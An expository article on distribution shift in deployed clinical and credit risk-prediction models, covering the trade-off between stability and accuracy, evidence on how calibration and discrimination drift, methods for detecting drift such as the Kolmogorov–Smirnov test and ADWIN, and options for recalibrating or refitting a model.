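# Stability versus accuracy when retraining deployed predictive models under distribution shift

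## Distribution shift and the choices it leaves for a deployed model

Hospitals, banks, insurers and public agencies use predictive models to estimate risks, such as the chance that a patient will develop sepsis or that a borrower will stop repaying. Such a model is a function that takes a set of inputs $X$ (age, temperature and blood results, or income and existing debts) and returns the probability of an outcome $Y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An analyst fits the function to past cases with recorded outcomes, called the training data, and staff then apply it to new cases, often for years. Distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, $P(X,Y)$, differs between the training data and the cases to which the model is applied.

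Distribution shift can make a model's predicted risks inaccurate, but a corrected version has no track record, and its predictions may differ from those staff have learned to work with. Owners therefore have to trade accuracy against stability, usually with incomplete evidence.

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan Hospital paused alerts from a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, because nurses reported too many of them. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter co-written by the chair of the committee that made the decision, attributes the problem to distribution shift, because the pandemic had changed what a fever implied about bacterial sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao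 and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of patients triggering an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. But Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may well have been right, because the remaining patients were sicker on average after elective surgery was cancelled.

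### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution factorises in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)\,P(X) = P(X|Y)\,P(Y)$$

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, sort shifts by which of these factors change and which stay put.

In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y|X)$ does not. Suppose an urban hospital buys a group of rural practices, and its patient population becomes older. If a patient with a given record carries the same risk as before, the shift is purely covariate, and a model that had learned $P(Y|X)$ exactly would still give every patient the correct risk. But a real model may have been fitted to few rural 80-year-olds, so its estimates for them can be poor.

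In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X|Y)$ does not. For example, influenza causes much the same symptoms in winter and summer, but far more people have it in winter. Suppose an analyst fits a model in winter, when 10% of a clinic's coughing patients have influenza, and the model gives one patient a risk of 30%. The patient's odds are 0.43, about 3.9 times the base odds of 0.11. By summer, only 5% of coughing patients have influenza. The same symptoms still multiply the base odds by 3.9, but the base odds are now 0.053, so the correct risk is 17%. Every patient's risk falls, but the ranking of patients by risk stays the same. As González and colleagues point out, $P(Y|X)$ has also changed, even though the disease still causes the same symptoms.

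Concept shift is a change in how inputs relate to the outcome that a new base rate cannot account for. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common example in lending. Two applicants with identical files, one from before a recession and one from during it, carry different risks. In medicine, effective treatment can cause concept shift. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in the *Supplement* to their letter, cite a cardiovascular model whose predictions drifted away from observed rates, most plausibly because more patients were taking statins.

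Real events rarely fit one definition. The same supplement describes the American switch from one set of diagnostic codes (ICD-9) to the next (ICD-10), when the frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20%, though patients' health had not suddenly changed. At Michigan, alert counts alone can't show whether patients were sicker, which would be covariate shift, or whether fever had taken on a new meaning, which would be concept shift.

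### Discrimination and calibration

Shift can damage a model in two ways, which need separate measures. The first is to its discrimination, which is how well the model ranks cases by risk. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case without it. The AUC is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. It depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so dividing them all by 100 would leave it unchanged, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*.

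Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about a fifth should have the event. Two of its measures come from fitting a small regression to the model's own predictions $\hat p$:

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(\hat p), \qquad \text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The calibration slope is $\beta$. Its ideal value is 1, and a value below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The calibration intercept is $\alpha$ with $\beta$ held at 1. Its ideal value is 0, and a positive value means that the predictions are too low on average. (Some work, such as *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together, so intercepts from different papers are not always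 comparable.)

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts cases into groups by predicted risk, takes the gap between mean prediction and observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Its value depends on how the analyst draws the groups. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, $\frac{1}{n}\sum(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$, and reflects both discrimination and calibration. Lower is better, but the score also depends on the base rate. A model that predicts the average risk for everyone scores 0.25 when half the cases have the event and 0.09 when a tenth do, so the Brier score may improve from one year to the next only because the event has become rarer.

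A model can rank patients well by risk but estimate the risk itself badly. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. Its developers had used data from patients seen between 1999 and 2012. The AUC of 0.91 and calibration slope of 0.93 were both good, but the calibration intercept was 0.81, which means that a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to an actual risk of about 20%. Since 10% is a common threshold for choosing more extensive surgery, an error of this size can affect which operation a patient has.

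### Why the evidence comes late

All of these measures need labels (recorded outcomes), which can take years to arrive in high-stakes uses. A lender, for example, may wait months or years to learn whether a borrower will default. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the wait at 12 to 36 months for credit, compared with 30 to 180 days for fraud. In *Comment*, a practitioner's account of credit scoring, Gayler (2006) notes that after waiting at least a year for defaults to show, the lender still needs time to gather enough applications, prepare the data, and build and install the model. The oldest training data are commonly three years old when the model goes live, and the model often runs for another three.

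Lenders can shorten the wait for labels by measuring default over a shorter period. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) uses default within nine months of opening an account. Even so, a lender would have had to wait until September 2008 for complete labels on accounts opened in December 2007, the month the paper gives as the start of the crash. A nine-month label also misses any later defaults.

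The delay also weakens some of the research on updating. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compare ways of maintaining a default model on 1.35 million American loans. Their retrained model for 2015 uses the outcomes of loans issued from 2012 to 2014, but a lender in January 2015 would not yet have had all of those outcomes. Their results for yearly retraining are therefore probably somewhat better than a lender could have achieved.

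### The owner's options

The smallest intervention is to leave the model alone. The next is recalibration, which corrects the predicted probabilities and keeps the underlying model. The usual corrections preserve the order of cases, so they cannot repair discrimination. Retraining re-estimates the model on newer data and can change both the ranking and the probabilities. The last resort is to switch the model off, as Michigan did, and fall back on unaided judgement or simpler rules. The loss depends on how much the model was helping, and Wong and colleagues remark that sepsis warning systems had not reliably improved patient outcomes.

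Finlayson and colleagues suggest recalibrating a model when a disease becomes more or less common, retraining it after a new treatment is introduced, and possibly deactivating it when something unforeseen happens. *Learning from drops* adds that the extent of the update should also depend on how much data the owner has. Cost also affects the choice, and Rahman and Tabassum assume that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration, to allow for computing, validation and governance.

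An owner can also try to avoid the choice by training a robust model from the start that performs acceptably across a range of distributions. Credit scorers have long done this informally. Gayler describes them favouring simple models and relationships they expect to last, rather than the best fit to the current sample. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, place robust training first in their scheme for maintaining hospital models, but warn that no model will withstand every shift.

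### Two senses of stability

"Stability" has two meanings in this literature, and they can pull in opposite directions. Version stability is similarity between successive versions of a model, in structure or in predictions. Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences*, treat it as consistency of structure across retrainings and weigh it against predictive power. Their concern is partly practical: Digalakis (2024) observes that users may hesitate to adopt a model, such as one for patient mortality, if it changes abruptly. Performance stability is steadiness of the deployed system's accuracy and calibration over time. Rahman and Tabassum measure it as the average yearly movement in AUC ($A_t$) and ECE ($C_t$) over $T$ years:

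$$V = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\left(|A_t-A_{t-1}| + |C_t-C_{t-1}|\right)$$

Suppose a recession raises a group of borrowers' true default risk from 5% to 8%. If the lender leaves the model alone, the group's predicted risk stays at 5%, so version stability is perfect but calibration worsens. If the lender updates the model to predict 8%, calibration holds, but an applicant whose file is identical to one from last year now gets a higher predicted risk and may be refused.

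On the real loans, retraining the model every year did not make its performance less steady. The retrained model had a volatility $V$ of 0.031, against 0.032 for the unchanged model, and a higher average AUC (0.661 against 0.608). Yearly recalibration, a much smaller intervention, raised volatility to 0.042, which Rahman and Tabassum attribute to fitting a new flexible correction to each year's data. With only nine yearly points, the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the ordering is suggestive at best. $V$ also does not reflect the level of performance, so a model that is equally bad every year gets the best possible score, zero.

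Stability and accuracy do not always conflict. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) compares models fitted to many time series at once with models fitted to a single series. When retrained less often, the many-series models could give steadier point forecasts without losing accuracy, while the single-series models usually became less accurate as they became more stable.

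### Opaque and transparent models

Some types of model make it easier than others to see what an update has changed. In a transparent model, a person can read off each input's exact contribution to a prediction. In logistic regression, the standard example, the logit of the risk is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a borrower's debt ratio contributes its value times its weight. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve and is just as readable. Opaque models have no such exact breakdown. They include deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees in which the effect of one input depends on the values of several others.

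The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues describes a hip-fracture model that took only raw X-ray images but relied heavily on signs of which scanner had produced the image and when the doctor had ordered it. Its performance dropped sharply when researchers compared patients matched on those variables. A new scanner could have made the model fail suddenly, and the model had no scanner coefficient that would have revealed this risk. Lenders have a further reason to prefer transparency, since according to Gayler they must justify each input operationally and legally, which is harder for an input that helps only in combination with others.

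### The case for updating and the case for caution

Those who favour frequent updating point to the harm an outdated model can do to current patients. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates this effect for a sepsis model trained on 2008–2010 data. Applied to 100 intensive-care patients admitted in 2017–2019, the model would miss one more of the 11 with sepsis, and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89, than its original performance implied. Over 5,000 admissions, that would be 50 more missed cases. On this view, leaving a model alone is a harmful decision, even though nobody has to approve it. The model's owner may also learn of the harm too late. Davis and colleagues note that hospitals have long relied on complaints from users, which may come only after bad predictions have reached patients. Lenders get their labels late,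 so by the time a lender can prove decay, it has already used the faulty scores on a year or more of applicants. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every updating strategy it tested gave better overall performance than not updating.

One argument against updating is that an updated model is a new and less tested model. The old version has been used for real decisions, and its users have had time to learn where it errs. The new version has been validated only on past data, and in credit its first real outcomes will arrive a year or more after launch. If it is worse for some group of people, they will be harmed in the meantime. More extensive updating also does not reliably improve accuracy. In the same comparison of strategies, refitting the model never beat simple recalibration and often needed far more data to match it. *The Need to Prioritize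 Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* reports that the general advice for small samples is not to update. Davis and colleagues warn that a statistically significant change in performance may have no clinical meaning, so some alarms are not worth acting on. Even a better model can disrupt the work around it. Rahman and Tabassum give the example of a lender whose scores shift sharply after an update, so that risk committees and regulators may have to approve its cut-offs again.

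## How deployed models lose accuracy and how the loss is detected

The risk of not retraining a model depends on how fast its performance declines. Researchers estimate that rate by freezing a model and comparing its predictions with outcomes from later years. Most of the long studies come from hospitals, and in most of them the model's ability to rank patients by risk lasted much longer than the accuracy of the predicted risks.

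### A decade without updates

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models that predict acute kidney injury beginning during a hospital stay. Some were regressions, and others were machine-learning models such as a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees) and a neural network. They then tested the models, without updating them, on each year's admissions up to 2012. Discrimination barely changed, with a c-statistic (the same as the AUC for a yes-or-no outcome) of roughly 0.75 throughout, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023). But all the models came to overestimate risk. The overestimate grew over the years in the regressions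 and stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

The models seem to have overestimated risk largely because kidney injury became less common. Its incidence fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, so a model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have overstated the risk by about a quarter. Patients also became older, and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer, which may have raised some predictions further. Davis, Lasko and colleagues linked the growing overestimate to the falling incidence, and the differences between model types to changes in how individual inputs related to the outcome.

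The evidence is too mixed to conclude that machine-learning models hold up better over time in general. *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) repeated the exercise for deaths within 30 days of admission, with models built on 2006 data. According to *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis that covers both studies, a logistic regression with an L2 penalty drifted about as little as the random forest. An L2 penalty is a form of regularization that shrinks a model's weights towards zero, so how strongly developers regularize a model may matter as much as its type. A review, *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, also cites a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression held up better. Its calibration slope stayed near 1 on later patients, while the slopes of tree-based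 models were between 0.88 and 0.93.

EuroSCORE, the second long case, estimates the chance that a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Its developers used data from 19,030 patients in eight countries, all from the last months of 1995 (Dong, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews of "Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models"*). In *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2012) compared its predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011. (The records come from a database for Great Britain and Ireland, so other papers often describe the study as British and Irish.) Over the decade, mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%.

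EuroSCORE's predicted risks rose because surgeons were operating on older patients, whose mean age rose from 64.6 to 67.2 years, and doing fewer simple bypass operations. Meanwhile, surgery had become safer for patients with the same characteristics, which EuroSCORE could not account for. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

By the end of the period, there were 37 deaths for every 100 that EuroSCORE predicted. Such errors also affect audits of surgical units, because auditors use these scores to divide each unit's actual deaths by its predicted deaths. With a national ratio of 0.37, a unit with twice the average death rate for patients at similar risk would have scored 0.74 and still looked better than expected.

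A new version, EuroSCORE II, followed in 2011 but soon had the same problem. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023) covers Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019 in three-month intervals and reports ratios of observed to expected deaths between 0.50 and 0.95, again with a good c-statistic (0.82 to 0.89). In British data, Dong and colleagues found that performance declined for EuroSCORE II and for five new machine-learning models trained on operations from 2012 to 2016. Their main measure averages five metrics, so it can't show whether ranking or calibration got worse.

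### Newer systems over shorter periods

These long studies applied old models to archived records. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) instead followed four systems in use by staff at one large healthcare organisation, for 18 to 24 months after launch. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their decision thresholds during that time. The table gives each measure before launch, in the first six months of use, and afterwards.

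| System and what it predicts | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| D: adverse outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

In systems A and B, the slope had clearly dropped within six months while the AUC had hardly moved. System D is an exception because its AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, when the uncertainty interval for its slope still included 1. System D also lost the most discrimination overall of the four systems.

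The decay is much faster than in the veterans' hospitals, but four systems in one organisation are too few to establish a typical rate. Kopanitsa also left out systems whose owners had retrained them or adjusted their thresholds, so the results describe models that nobody maintained.

In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) reported less alarming results. They built separate models of kidney injury, sepsis and delirium for two German hospitals, a community hospital and a heart and diabetes centre. They simulated deployment by training the models on earlier years and testing them on later ones, up to 2021. Some of the team worked for Dedalus, a health-software company. None of the six models' AUCs changed significantly from year to year. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at the community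 hospital and slightly for sepsis at the heart centre, but did not shift for kidney injury at either hospital.

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues conclude that the shifts did not affect the models' clinical usefulness. They measured this by net benefit, which credits a model for each true alarm and subtracts a penalty for each false one:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

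Here $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of true and false alarms among $N$ patients, and $t$ is the predicted risk at which the alarm goes off. At the community hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. The number of alerts per case of sepsis therefore rose from about seven to about ten. But at the hospital's alarm threshold of 2.67%, a false alarm subtracts only a thirty-sixth as much from the measure as a true alarm adds. The measure therefore changes very little, although nurses would probably notice the extra alerts.

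The largest study of a deployed model, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), examines a score that ranks more than five million US veterans by their risk of entering hospital or dying within 90 days. The study applied the score's original coefficients to 27.8 million yearly records. Of the veterans in the top tenth by risk, 18.3% had the outcome in the first year of the study and 14.3% in the last, though the AUC was stable. Nearly all of this fall occurred because the outcome became rarer, going from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%, while the score still flagged a tenth of them. The top tenth included about 48% of the outcomes in both years, so the score's ranking had hardly got worse.

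Kolla and colleagues associate the decline mainly with the COVID-19 pandemic and found no significant drift in the years before it. But the largest drop in their yearly figures, from about 18% to 16%, came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. Outcomes for the later group extend only to March 2020, when the pandemic was just reaching American hospitals, so something else probably contributed.

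### The 91% figure

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets and observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations. This statistic is often repeated and suggests that decay is almost universal. Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, titled a blog post *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*.

None of these combinations was a deployed model or a classifier of risk. The models predicted quantities: the next day's temperature or humidity in Basel, waiting times at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 airports, and the next day's closing price of 11 shares. For each combination, Vela and colleagues simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time they picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from some random number of days later. They then divided the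 mean squared error on the later data by the error at training time:

$$E_{rel}(dT) = \frac{MSE(t_0+dT)}{MSE(t_0)}$$

A value of 2 means that the mean squared error has doubled by the time the model is $dT$ days old. The 91% combines slow growth in error, sudden breakdowns after long periods of good performance, and errors that become more variable. The 128 combinations are also far from independent, since shares tend to move together and the same storm can delay flights at several airports. Some failures result from the choice of model. A random forest can't predict a share price above the highest in its training year, so its error has to grow if the price keeps rising.

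So the figure cannot be used to estimate how many hospital or credit models decay, and it does not cover AUC or calibration. The same paper's comparison of two models on one dataset is more useful to a model's owner. A neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while a penalised linear regression trained on the same data stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that an owner cannot decide when to retrain from data drift alone.

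### Why calibration usually fails first

This is partly mathematical, because a pure label shift, as in the influenza example, makes every prediction wrong but leaves the AUC unchanged. If the incidence of kidney injury falls from 7.7% to 6.2% in this way, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has a true risk of 16.5%. Any other change that raises or lowers everyone's risk without changing how patients rank has the same effect, such as a better anaesthetic that helps all patients about equally.

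A change lowers the AUC only if it affects some patients differently from others with similar scores. For example, a treatment might help only diabetics, or the model might stop receiving an input that used to separate high-risk from low-risk patients. System D in Kopanitsa's study looks like an example of the second. Its inputs were measurements that software extracted from scans. The extraction became less complete, and the model's ranking of patients worsened early.

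Whether calibration or ranking declines first also depends on how the loss is measured. In the first six months, the average calibration slope in Kopanitsa's four systems fell by 0.11 and the average AUC by 0.02, but the two measures have different scales, so the sizes of these losses can't be compared directly. How serious each loss is depends on how staff use the score. A clinic that phones the 50 patients with the highest scores each week needs only accurate ranking and can tolerate poor calibration, while one that acts above a fixed risk, as surgeons do with ovarian tumours, needs good calibration too.

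### Changes in records rather than in patients

A model's only information about a patient is the record, which also depends on how the hospital works. If doctors order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis, a model trained on those records will learn to predict higher risk when a result is present. If the hospital later orders the test for every emergency patient, the presence of a result no longer indicates danger, although the patients are no different. When the record is delayed, a fever from six hours ago still raises a patient's score after the temperature has come down, so the predictions become too extreme and the calibration slope falls below 1.

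Kopanitsa compared the two kinds of change by regressing the monthly calibration slope on several indicators. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of missing inputs was associated with a fall in the slope of 0.42 standard deviations for system A and 0.38 for system B. For changes in patient demographics, the corresponding falls were between 0.03 and 0.06 in all four systems, too small to distinguish from zero. In pooled models, indicators of data quality and workflow explained a further 21 to 28% of the variation in the slope, and indicators of the patient population explained a further 5 to 7%. Most of the new gaps in systems A and B were in inputs that depend on timing, such as recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms that staff had not yet completed.

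This is an association over about two years in one organisation. The mix of patients may not have changed enough to affect the model much, and a hospital that merged with another might get the opposite result. Missing data and miscalibration also both grew over time, which can happen without one causing the other. In the longer studies, the fall in the rate of the outcome accounted for most of the observed loss of performance. But some of those falls may have come from changes in care or coding, so the evidence doesn't cleanly separate the effects of changes in patients from those of changes in records.

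The German study gives another hint that how outcomes are recorded matters. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues took their sepsis and delirium labels from the billing codes that staff assign at discharge, and their kidney-injury labels from a fixed rule applied to laboratory values. Calibration shifted only for sepsis and delirium. The researchers suspect that coding habits changed, which would mean that part of the shift came from the labels, but they did not test this.

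### What a change in the inputs can reveal

The quickest way to check for a loss of accuracy is to compare recent inputs with old ones, since this needs no outcomes. However, the comparison can raise a false alarm or miss a real loss of accuracy. Suppose a model predicts sepsis from a single input, whether the patient has a fever. In the training data, 10% of patients have a fever, and sepsis occurs in 20% of those patients and 2% of the others. The model has learned these two risks exactly. The table shows results for 1,000 later patients in two scenarios.

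| | As in training | More patients have a fever | Fever means something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| True risk with a fever | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Cases of sepsis the model predicts | 38 | 74 | 38 |
| Actual cases | 38 | 74 | 28 |

When more patients have a fever, the inputs change a lot but every prediction remains correct, so an alarm would send an analyst to investigate a model that is still accurate. In the last column, the model gives every patient with a fever twice the correct risk because, for example, a new virus is causing many of the fevers. No test on the inputs or the predictions can detect this change, because the inputs look the same as before and the predictions depend only on them.

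Something similar happened with the veterans' score. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in the first and last years that Kolla and colleagues studied, while the true rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Monitoring only the average prediction would not have revealed the problem.

The standard method is a two-sample test. The analyst takes a reference sample, such as the training data, and a recent sample, such as last month's records, and tests the hypothesis that both come from the same distribution. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give the general rule, which is to raise an alarm when some measure of the discrepancy exceeds a preset threshold. For a single numerical input, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For each possible value, it takes the share of each sample at or below that value, and $D$ is the largest gap between the two shares. With large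 samples of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level if

$$D > 1.36\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2}{n_1 n_2}}$$

With 1,000 records in each sample, the threshold is 0.061. If ages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 16.5 years, as among the veterans, a difference of about two and a half years in mean age reaches that threshold. With 100,000 records in each sample, a difference of three months is enough. A large hospital will therefore get alarms about changes that no doctor would care about. Kolla and colleagues avoided this by counting an input as shifted only if its mean had moved by at least a tenth of a standard deviation.

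Testing many inputs also produces false alarms. A team that tests 40 stable inputs every week at the 5% level will get about two a week. Dividing the level by 40 cuts this to two or three a year but makes real shifts harder to detect. Separate tests also miss changes in how inputs occur together, for example if high blood pressure becomes more common among the young and less common among the old. A team can detect such changes by training a second model to distinguish old records from new ones. If its AUC on records it has not seen is clearly above 0.5, the two samples differ in some input or combination of inputs.

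Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and people who see too many start to ignore the real ones. A false alarm wastes more effort if the owner changes the model in response. Kolla and colleagues found 19 inputs with marked shifts, mostly measures of veterans' health care use, laboratory results and vital signs. They retrained the score on the 2016 data without the inputs they suspected, but its performance declined just as much as before, so making that change in response to the alarms would not have helped.

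### Watching the errors

Once outcomes arrive, the owner can monitor the model's mistakes directly. A simple rule, which Guan and colleagues state formally, is to raise an alarm when performance on recent cases falls more than a set margin below performance at validation. Choosing how many recent cases to use is difficult, because a short window gives noisy results and a long one includes older cases that hide a recent change.

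ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), an algorithm that Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, adjusts the window as it goes. Take a stream with a 1 for each wrong classification and a 0 for each right one. After each new value, ADWIN does the following:

1. It splits the stored values into an older part of size $n_0$ and a newer part of size $n_1$.
2. It compares the average error in the two parts.
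3. If the averages differ by more than $\epsilon$, it signals a change and drops the oldest values.
4. It repeats this for the other possible splits. If no split shows a large enough difference, it keeps everything and the window grows.

The threshold is

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{1/n_0 + 1/n_1}, \qquad n = n_0+n_1$$

where $\delta$ limits the chance of a false alarm at each check. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 10% to 15%, and the owner sets $\delta$ to 0.05. With 1,000 cases before the change and 1,000 after it, $m$ is 500 and $\epsilon$ is 0.11, so a difference of 0.05 goes unnoticed. It takes about 5,500 cases on each side before $\epsilon$ falls to 0.05. A second version of the threshold, which takes account of how much the errors vary, needs about 2,800.

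The delay then depends on how quickly cases arrive and how long their outcomes take. System D in Kopanitsa's study made roughly 3,000 to 4,000 predictions a month, and its outcomes took 7 to 30 days to arrive. Even with the more sensitive version, its owners would have needed about a month to collect enough cases and up to another month for the last outcomes. A lender with the same volume and a 12-month default label would detect the change more than a year after it happened. The values that ADWIN keeps in its window after detection come mostly from after the change, however, so the matching cases are natural candidates for retraining.

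Lowering $\delta$ reduces false alarms but slows detection. A false alarm also makes the algorithm discard good data and rebuild its window.

For risk models, the choice of what to feed into the stream matters even more. If a kidney-injury model classifies a patient as a future case only when the predicted risk is above 50%, and almost no one reaches this level, nearly all its errors are missed cases. As kidney injury becomes rarer, the error rate falls from about 7.7% to 6.2%, so the model appears to improve while its predicted risks become too high. Feeding in the signed difference between outcome and predicted risk, $y-\hat p$, reveals the problem, because the average difference moves from 0 to −1.5 percentage points.

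### Watching calibration

The most direct check compares the number of events with the sum of the predicted risks. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 7.7% and the true rate has dropped to 6.2%. Among 1,000 patients, the model predicts 77 events and about 62 occur. The shortfall of 15 is less than twice the standard deviation (about 8), so it could be due to chance. Among 4,000 patients, the shortfall is about 60 and the standard deviation is about 17, which leaves little doubt that the model overestimates risk.

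This comparison can miss errors that cancel out, so the owner should also re-estimate the calibration slope periodically, which takes more data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group for any validation. At an incidence of 6.2%, 100 such cases require about 1,600 patients. A unit that admits 200 patients a month would need eight months to reach that number, plus the delay in the labels.

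A single summary figure can hide miscalibration in the part of the risk range that matters. At the German community hospital, the calibration curves for sepsis and delirium moved away from the ideal line at high predicted risks, yet the expected calibration error showed no clear upward trend. To calculate this error, Cabanillas Silva and colleagues put equal numbers of patients in each group. Because both conditions are rare, most groups consisted of low-risk patients whose predictions were still about right. The miscalibration in the veterans' score was also in the highest-risk groups, where predictions most influence care. It makes sense to check calibration separately around the threshold at which staff act.

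Repeated checks produce false alarms here as well. An owner who tests a perfectly calibrated model every month at the 5% level has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm within two years. A false alarm does little harm if the owner responds by looking at the data again, but an automatic correction may replace good probabilities with ones fitted to noise. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, built a detection system so that owners could base updates on evidence of drift.

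Because labels take time to arrive, Kopanitsa recommends monitoring missing and late inputs in real time, investigating when they get worse, and using outcomes to confirm the damage later. In the four systems, these signals changed before calibration did or at the same time. This is promising, and a broken data feed is worth repairing anyway. But the link between missing inputs and calibration was strongest in systems A and B, where outcomes arrived within two weeks. It was only about half as strong in C and D, where outcomes could take a month or more and an early warning would have been most useful. Kopanitsa also measured correlations and did not test an alarm, so it is still unclear how many false alerts a hospital would have to investigate for each real failure it caught.

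## Recalibrating, revising or refitting a model, and on how much data

After detecting a loss of accuracy, a model's owner still has to decide how much of the model to change. Re-estimating more parameters lets the model adapt to more kinds of shift and can correct errors that a smaller change would leave in place. But the analyst has to estimate each extra parameter from recent cases with known outcomes. There may be only a few hundred of those, so changing too much may replace sound estimates with noisy ones.

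### From one parameter to all of them

*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review of 70 guidance papers, found that they mostly recommend recalibrating the model, revising the effects of individual inputs, or adding new inputs. The table lists the main updates that keep the same inputs. $Z_0$ is a case's log-odds under the old model. For a regression with $p$ inputs, $Z_0 = \alpha + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$, and for an opaque model it is the logit of the predicted risk.

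| Update | Updated log-odds $Z$ or risk | Parameters estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept correction | $Z = a + Z_0$ | 1 |
| Intercept and slope | $Z = a + bZ_0$ | 2 |
| Isotonic recalibration | $\hat p_{new} = g(\hat p)$, where $g$ never decreases | one per step of $g$ |
| Partial revision | $Z = a + bZ_0 + \sum_{j \in S} c_j x_j$ | 2, plus one per input in $S$ |
| Full refit | $Z = a + \sum_{j=1}^{p} b_j x_j$ | $p+1$ |
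| Bayesian updating | as for a full refit, but starting from $b \sim N(\hat b_{old},\, \hat\Sigma_{old}/\xi)$ | $p+1$, held near the old values |

An intercept correction adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds. The analyst fits a logistic regression to recent cases with the coefficient of the old model's log-odds, $Z_0$, fixed at 1, which makes the average predicted risk equal to the observed rate. Adding a slope also stretches or shrinks the differences between cases, so it can moderate predictions that have become too extreme. Both corrections need only the old predictions and the outcomes. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* points out that hospitals can therefore pool data for them without exchanging patients' full records.

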